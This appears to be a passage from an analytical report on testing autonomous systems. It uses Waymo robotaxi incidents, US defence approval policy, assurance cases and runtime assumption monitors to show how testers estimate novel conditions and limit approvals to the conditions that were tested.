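A team separate from the developers could likewise flood a lane of a test track the night before the car arrives. Each surprise works only once, because the developers will then prepare for it, and the method depends on the team's imagination. The results are also harder to judge than in Monopoly, where the evaluators know who won however odd the rules have become. They know whether the car crashed in the flooded lane, but they still have to decide whether waiting ten minutes was sensible.

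### Estimating how much is still missing

Testers can estimate how often a system will meet something new without knowing what it will be. Suppose a team sorts 10,000 recorded traffic situations into types and finds 120 types that occur exactly once. The Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next situation belongs to a type the team has never seen:

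P(new type) ≈ N₁ / n = 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

N₁ is the number of types seen once, and n is the number of situations. We can see why this works by removing each situation in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 9,999. For 120 of the 10,000 situations it does not, so somebody who had seen all the others would have found the removed one new. The estimate is subject to chance. If another 50 types occurred exactly twice, a common approximation gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.9 to 1.5 per cent.

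The rule covers all the missing types together, while the earlier calculation for trips without a horse covers only one. Here, that calculation would put horses in fewer than about 3 of every 10,000 situations, but all the types the team hasn't seen may together account for 120 of every 10,000.

The rule partly avoids the objection that Sparrow and colleagues raise to statistical sampling, because it doesn't require knowing how often each condition occurs. But the recorded situations must be independent and come from the same mixture as future ones. If the team recorded only in summer, the estimate doesn't apply to snowy conditions.

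The result also depends heavily on how the team defines a type. If it has separate types for a fallen cone, a crushed cone and a cone with a hat on it, many types will occur only once. If it uses "damaged or unusual cone" for all of them, the number of types that occur only once may drop from 120 to 15, and the estimate from 1.2 to 0.15 per cent. A team that treated every difference as a new type would get 100 per cent, because no two situations are identical in every detail. A team should settle its definitions before it counts and publish them with the estimate.

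Missing variables cause a worse problem. If the people who sort the recordings have no type for standing water, they may file a flooded lane under "wet road", a type they have seen thousands of times. The flood then doesn't raise the estimate at all. To avoid this, the sorters need the original video and the freedom to create new types.

The team also has to choose what counts as one observation. A power cut may produce thousands of encounters with dark traffic lights in one day, so "dark traffic light" will soon look like a familiar type. But a day on which a third of the city's lights are dark may have occurred only once, and that type won't appear in a record that lists each junction separately. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the new situations will be dangerous. If 1.2 per cent of situations are new and 1 in 100 of those is dangerous, about one situation in 8,300 will be both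 new and dangerous.

### Stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis have had several well-documented failures since 2025. Such failures are rare relative to the size of the service. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites a company statement that it provides over half a million trips a week. Regulators act most readily when a car breaks an existing rule, so their files probably contain a larger share of foreseeable failures than a random sample would.

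Waymo designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it released a version that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

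The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo identified the cause in October and, between 5 and 17 November, installed an update that prioritized staying still for the bus over moving out of the way. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

This was foreseeable, since every American driver learns to stop for school buses and a tester could have worked out the expected decision in a minute. The new prediction method had interacted badly with an old rule. In ISO 21448 terms, the update had turned a known, harmless scenario into a hazardous one. Waymo could probably have caught the problem by rerunning a good set of old school-bus tests on the new software.

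According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November about software updates. Some of those five cars may not have had the new software yet, but that cannot explain the cars that passed a bus in January 2026. On 12 January, a car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The car would have met two of the general standards by stopping and asking for help, but the agent's answer was wrong.

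### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent and wait for it before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

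They also worked for the first few hours of this one. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual number, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car continued by itself. The count also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark traffic lights. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with vehicles.

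*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Waymo said it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city recorded at least four involving driverless cars of any company. The city expects that its count is too low because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

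In the event that Waymo called a "novel challenge", the unusual factor was how many cars asked for help at once. Dark traffic lights were not novel, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. A model of one car at one junction has no variable for simultaneous requests, so a tester who used such a model could not have found the problem. But Sparrow and colleagues had warned in 2018 that machines with the same design and training may all fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. Anyone who multiplied the number of cars by the likely number of requests per car could have seen that the remote agents might fall behind. Stanford CIS also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

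Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as being without power so that cars there ask less often. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that city supervisors at a March 2026 hearing doubted that the company's promises were sufficient. The changes deal with another power cut, but an earthquake could also block streets and cut communications. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that this outage had already knocked out mobile networks. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. SFMTA similarly asks for emergency plans that companies have to test in exercises with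 the city. Such exercises would let people look for variables missing from the model before a disaster happens.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. FOX 7 Austin reports in *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* that the water swept the car away.

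The developers had anticipated the water, since the software had a variable for it, and flash floods are common in Texas. The car detected the hazard but responded badly. Waymo identified the problem as specific to faster roads, where its cars might slow for deep water without stopping.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles before it had a final remedy. In the meantime, it changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. In effect, it narrowed the operational design domain instead of correcting the decision. This approach depends on knowing in advance where it will flood. A month later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during rush hour. Waymo told AJC that the flooding began before authorities sent a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts are just one of the inputs it uses. Several cars got stuck, though only one needed recovery,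 and the service stopped for a week, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026).

Waymo did not answer AJC's question about how its cars would respond to water from a burst main. No weather forecast would keep a car away from such water, so the car would have to make the right decision by itself. An overcautious rule can also disrupt traffic. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked traffic in front of water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble. Testers need a limit for depth, and perhaps for current, before they can say which of these cars was wrong and by how much.

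### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases a sensible rule took priority over a more important one.

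Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car may be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. In November, three more cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, citing "recurring incursions". Chen (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* that Waymo issued another recall.

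Road authorities plan most such closures days ahead and mark them with signs and cones. By November, Waymo also had its own records of 13 similar failures, so it knew which variable to model and which decision to expect. Its June tests either left out the conditions at Burlingame or passed software that could not handle them.

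## Approving a system for stated conditions and checking that they hold

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways instead of banning them altogether. An approval based on tests should be limited in a similar way. Tests never cover every condition, so whoever approves a system has to state the conditions that the evidence covers, and somebody has to notice when those conditions stop holding.

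### An assurance case for one merge

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, calls it a dependability case. Its three parts are a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them.

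Here is a short case for the car at the cones, with invented figures. The claim is that when the right-hand lane is closed on a city street with a 50 km/h limit, the car merges left or stops before the first cone, and decides wrongly at no more than 1 in 1,000 closures. The claim depends on four assumptions about the environment.

| Assumption | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The first cone is visible from at least 35 m | Measured at closures on 60 streets; the shortest distance was 38 m | Crews elsewhere may place cones closer to a bend |
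| The car can brake at 4 m/s² or more | Emergency stops on 20 wet streets; the weakest was 4.6 m/s² | Nobody measured the other streets, or any street in frost |
| A vehicle in the left-hand lane exceeds 65 km/h in at most 1 merge in 1,000 | Roadside counts | The counts cover weekdays only |
| The left-hand lane has no water deeper than 10 cm | None; the testers added this after the water main burst | How often it happens, and whether the car can tell |

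If the car can brake at 4 m/s² and responds in half a second, it needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it can stop safely for any cone it detects from 35 metres if it finds no gap to merge into. As evidence that the car chooses gaps correctly, the testers rely on 3,000 supervised merges, 50 on each of the 60 streets, without a wrong decision. By the 3/n rule, this supports an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

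A reviewer should look for ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is true. The merges are a weak point because they all took place on the same 60 streets. If the car's mistakes depend on street layout, 60 streets without a mistake show only that fewer than about 5 per cent of streets would cause one. The evidence therefore supports the claim much better on those 60 streets than in the rest of the city.

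The people who approve the car can respond to each doubt by restricting the permission, asking for more tests or accepting the risk. They might limit the car to the 60 streets and keep it in the depot when frost is likely. If they accept the uncertainty about weekend traffic, a named person should sign for it. The assumptions in the table then become conditions of the permission.

### Certifying tasks and widening licences

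Task-based certification approves a system separately for each of its duties. Armed forces already approve people this way. A sailor might qualify separately in steering, standing watch and launching a boat. A car could likewise receive one certificate for merging and another for yielding to pedestrians. Such certificates are easy to understand, and failing one task doesn't delay approval for the others.

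A certificate for merging may not mention frost, because examiners expect people to slow down on ice without being told. Separate certificates for two tasks also don't cover a situation that requires both at once, such as a road worker stepping out while the car is merging. An assurance case takes longer to write, but it makes the assumptions explicit. The two methods work well together if each certificate has its own assurance case.

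Tate and colleagues propose licences that widen as evidence accumulates. They compare these licences to a driving licence, which permits someone to drive certain vehicles for certain purposes but doesn't prove beyond all doubt that they drive well. A machine's licence would specify its missions, environments and concept of operations.

Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Strong wind pushes it off its path and makes its speed estimates less accurate, which is dangerous near trees, buildings and utility poles. Its licence could widen in three steps:

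1. Light wind over flat terrain.
2. Stronger wind over flat terrain, or light wind over terrain with obstacles, each with its own evidence.
3. General operations, including strong wind among obstacles.

The last step needs new evidence even if the drone already has both licences from the second step. Suppose the drone can drift as far as 6 metres off course in strong wind, which is harmless over open fields. In light wind it drifts by 1 metre, so it can safely pass 4 metres from a pole. In strong wind, the same route could take it into the pole.

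A military could start using the drone after the first step if a fair-weather drone is useful enough. Tate and colleagues want data from those flights to support wider licences. Ten thousand calm flights may show that the drone detects poles reliably, which matters in any wind. But a drone that obeys its licence never flies in strong wind, so somebody still has to test it in those conditions.

A system that learns in service may change its behaviour without an update, so Tate and colleagues recommend repeating tests at intervals, after certain events, or both. If the new results support only a narrower licence, the operator may be able to restore the system's original version. If requirements change, engineers have to change the design and then renew the licence. In 2016, Tate and colleagues considered existing methods insufficient to support fielding systems that learn, and found little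 practical guidance on combining licences for individual modules into a licence for the whole system.

### What US defence policy requires

US defence policy contains parts of this approach. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including certain operator-supervised defences against sudden attacks.

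A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the scope of the original approvals. Officials could decide this more easily if the original approval included a written list of assumptions to compare with the new environment. The armed services must also arrange monitoring to identify when a change in the design or the environment requires more testing.

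Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, don't need this senior review if they aren't intended to work autonomously in any mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that some weapons could technically operate autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Having a human operator is then an assumption about how the weapon will be used, so an evaluator should ask what prevents a unit from removing the operator under pressure.

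A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. No replacement appears to be public yet, so the requirements described here are from the 2023 version.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, meaning tests in realistic conditions of use, for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, whether armed or not. Among other things, it requires the following:

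- Testers keep a dataset that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data.
- The test strategy includes a plan for noticing changes in the design or environment that may require new tests.
- The programme manager sets the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding.
- Test organisations support monitoring in service, such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.
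- Test organisations also make it possible to detect data drift in time, meaning a growing difference between the data the system receives and the data it learned from.

The manual leaves each programme to set its own numerical limits. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover a military planning agent built on a language model.

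*Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares the Department of Defense's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and asking users for feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but the policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO did not assess reforms that the department ordered in November 2025, which include reducing test oversight.

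GAO was mainly concerned with delivering weapons faster, so its findings don't show how well the department judges autonomous decisions. But licences that allow more as evidence accumulates also depend on repeated tests and reports from users. GAO reports that major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. A model of the environment built at the start of such a programme could be badly out of date before anyone uses the weapon.

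In a later GAO survey of officials from 10 of the department's AI projects, three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, since the department has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage.

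The department wants faster decisions. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo of 28 September 2026 directs officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals for counter-drone systems when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and to reuse another service's test results for commanders who face the same threat. Such approvals resemble a narrow first licence. But the same drone may be harder to detect over a city than over a desert, so officials should also check that the earlier test's environment matches the commander's.

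According to a 19 October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which autonomous systems the Pentagon expands or cuts. Combat is realistic, but evaluators rarely get reliable ground truth from it, and good results in one theatre may not carry over to another.

### From an assumption to a check

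An assumption monitor is a component that checks during operation whether the conditions assumed in testing still hold. To build one, engineers need a quantity to measure, a limit and a response. For the car at the cones, they might choose these:

| Assumption | Measurement | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cone visible from 35 m | Length of unobstructed view along the lane | Below 38 m | Slow down until the car can stop within its view |
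| Braking of at least 4 m/s² | Wheel slip during gentle braking, road temperature | Estimate below 4.5 m/s² | Slow down and warn the other cars |
| Very few vehicles above 65 km/h in the left-hand lane | Radar speed of each approaching vehicle | Above 62 km/h | Let the vehicle pass before merging, and record it |
| No water deeper than 10 cm | None on the car | None | Avoid streets with reported flooding |

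The limits are stricter than the assumptions because the measurements contain errors. If the radar can be wrong by 3 km/h, the true speed may be 65 km/h when it reads 62. The last row shows an assumption that engineers have written down but can't yet check. They can add a sensor, rely on outside reports or narrow the permission.

The car doesn't have to stop when a condition fails. If its braking falls to 2 m/s², it can continue at 39 km/h, because it can still stop within 35 metres from that speed. But the monitor has to confirm problems quickly, because at 50 km/h the car travels another 14 metres for every second this takes.

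Other runtime assurance components check the car's own state. One common design combines complex driving software with a simple controller that can only brake and stay in lane. A switch hands over control while the simple controller can still prevent a collision. Engineers can test the simple controller much more thoroughly, so they don't need to prove as much about the complex software. But if the switch is set for braking of 4 m/s², it will act too late on ice unless the monitor sends it the lower braking estimate.

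The same method works for software agents. Suppose testers assumed that a calendar program always confirms a booking within two seconds. A monitor can time the reply, and if the reply is late, the agent can check whether the meeting already exists before trying to book it again.

Some assumptions are hard to check by measurement. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon has to complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to end the attack or ask the operator for more input. The weapon can check time and area with a clock and a position sensor. But Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has broken up. The swarm may still be within its permitted time and area, but it is unclear whether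 the scattered tanks are still the group that the commander selected.

Monitors also need their own tests. Tate and colleagues cite a fault on the Boeing 787. Developers built a check for misaligned transponder data into the software that handles such errors. They set no standard for the new error handling and didn't monitor it during tests, so they didn't know how often the data were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

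### Monitors for verified agents

Mathematical proofs about an agent's decisions can depend on assumptions too. Sometimes a property holds only if certain sequences of perceptions never occur, so engineers exclude those sequences from the model they use for the proof. In 2018, Angelo Ferrando, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues published a way to check during operation whether any excluded sequence occurs.

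The assumptions about the environment are written as a trace expression, a formal description of the sequences of events that may occur. The model checker uses this expression to determine what the agent might perceive, and tries to prove that the agent behaves correctly in all those cases. During operation, a monitor checks events against the same expression and reports any that don't fit.

Suppose a proof about the car assumes that every obstacle is at least 10 metres away when the car first detects it. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the car first detects her at 6 metres. The monitor reports that the assumption has been violated. The car may still brake correctly, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

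Because the model checker and the monitor use the same expression, engineers can't accidentally prove the agent correct under one assumption and monitor a different one. However, the monitor receives only the events that the system reports, so it can't react to anything the sensors miss.

A driving network that works directly with images is harder to monitor, because nobody can list all the images it will handle correctly. Andrea Stocco and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce ordinary images from a simulated car's camera. If it reproduces a new image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data, so the monitor raises an alarm. In 2020, they reported that this method predicted 77 per cent of the car's failures, up to 6 seconds ahead. In 2022, Stocco and other colleagues reported predicting 98 per cent, up to 3 seconds ahead. Their method used maps showing which parts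 of the image most influence the driving network.

Both studies used simulated driving, and the researchers caused many of the failures by changing the weather and lighting or damaging the driving network. Detection rates on real roads could be quite different. An operator also can't tell from a high detection rate how many of the alarms will be false.

### One real alarm in 106

Like the detector for unfamiliar scenes, an assumption monitor can raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Suppose 1 situation in 10,000 breaks the assumptions behind a permission. A monitor catches 95 per cent of these and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. In a million situations:

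- 100 break the assumptions, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 do not, and the monitor raises about 9,999 false alarms.

That makes 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 1 in 106. The general formula is

P(real, given an alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of situations that break the assumptions, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. If a car meets 200 situations a day, its monitor will raise about two alarms a day, and one of them will be real roughly every 53 days. A remote operator who investigates each alarm will soon expect them all to be false.

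The table compares possible improvements.

| Monitor | Real alarms per million situations | False alarms per million situations | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, 1% false alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| Catches 100%, 1% false alarms | 100 | 9,999 | 1 in 101 |
| Catches 95%, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Two independent monitors of the first kind, both of which must raise an alarm | 90 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

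Perfect detection hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, because nearly all alarms come from ordinary situations. Requiring two monitors to agree raises that share a great deal if their errors are independent, although together they miss 10 violations instead of 5. If both react to the same low sun, they will often raise false alarms together. If the second monitor confirms half of the first one's false alarms, only about 1 alarm in 56 will be real.

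Whether 1 in 106 is acceptable depends on how the car responds to an alarm. If it slows down for five seconds after each one, passengers may hardly notice. If it stops in a live lane, the false alarms could cause more accidents than the real ones prevent. Engineers can therefore use a mild response for any alarm and a stronger one only when a second monitor confirms the alarm.

The share of alarms that are real also changes with the conditions. During a flood, perhaps 1 situation in 20 breaks the assumptions, and about five alarms in six are real. A monitor that uses weather warnings can respond more strongly on such days, but the warnings won't help when the flood comes from a burst water main.

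The 95 per cent figure is hard to establish. Testers would need about a million situations from ordinary service to collect 100 real violations. If the monitor caught 95 of those, its true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent. Testers can stage more violations on a track, but these may be easier to detect than those in service.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

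Before the water main burst, the testers' list of conditions did not include standing water. As the car drove towards the water, all the checks would have passed, because the monitors would have measured a long view, good grip on the dry road leading to the flood, and no fast vehicles in the left-hand lane. A monitor compares a measurement with a limit, and the engineers had chosen neither for standing water.

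Monitors can sometimes detect the effects of an unknown condition. If the car slows down much more than its engine and brakes can explain, or other drivers repeatedly turn around in front of it, something is wrong, even if the model has no entry for the cause. On a flooded road, however, the unexplained drag begins only after the car has entered the water.

A monitor that detects unfamiliar images may react earlier, but it relies on dangerous situations looking unusual. Shallow and deep water can look the same from the driver's seat. Similarly, a software agent may receive an ordinary-looking request from somebody who has no right to make it.

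### Revising the model from service data

Service data can expose missing assumptions, but only if the operator records more than alarms. In the example of a million situations, the monitor misses five violations among nearly 990,000 situations without an alarm. A random check of 1,000 of those situations would almost certainly find none of them. The operator has a better chance of finding the violations in records that don't depend on the monitor, such as complaints, damage reports, police logs and takeovers by remote operators. It should also review situations where a measurement came close to its limit.

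How the testers change the environmental model depends on what they found. If the wind was stronger than any value in the model, they extend the range. If two conditions coincide more often than expected, they correct the frequencies. If the model has no way to describe what happened, they add a variable and derive new expected decisions.

Testers should decide beforehand how much evidence will trigger a revision. The assurance case assumes that vehicles in the left-hand lane exceed 65 km/h in at most 1 merge in 1,000. In a month with 3,000 merges, this means about three such vehicles. Five would be no reason for concern, because chance alone would produce at least that many in nearly 20 per cent of months. Nine or more would occur by chance in only about 0.4 per cent of months, so nine should trigger a revision. A team that checks 20 assumptions every month needs triggers this strict, because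 a 5 per cent chance of a false trigger for each assumption would produce about one false trigger a month.

The assurance case also helps the team decide what to retest. Standing water affects the claims about merging and stopping, but probably not the claim that the car reads speed limits correctly. The team therefore reruns the merging and stopping tests with standing water. It also has to check any video of the 3,000 earlier merges, because only those that took place in shallow water could provide any evidence about the new condition.

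Until the new results arrive, the operator has to decide whether to let the cars keep driving. It can keep them off streets with old water mains, require a remote operator's approval before they enter standing water, or suspend the service. Each restriction depends on new assumptions, such as that the map of the pipes is accurate or that there are enough remote operators, and somebody has to check those too.
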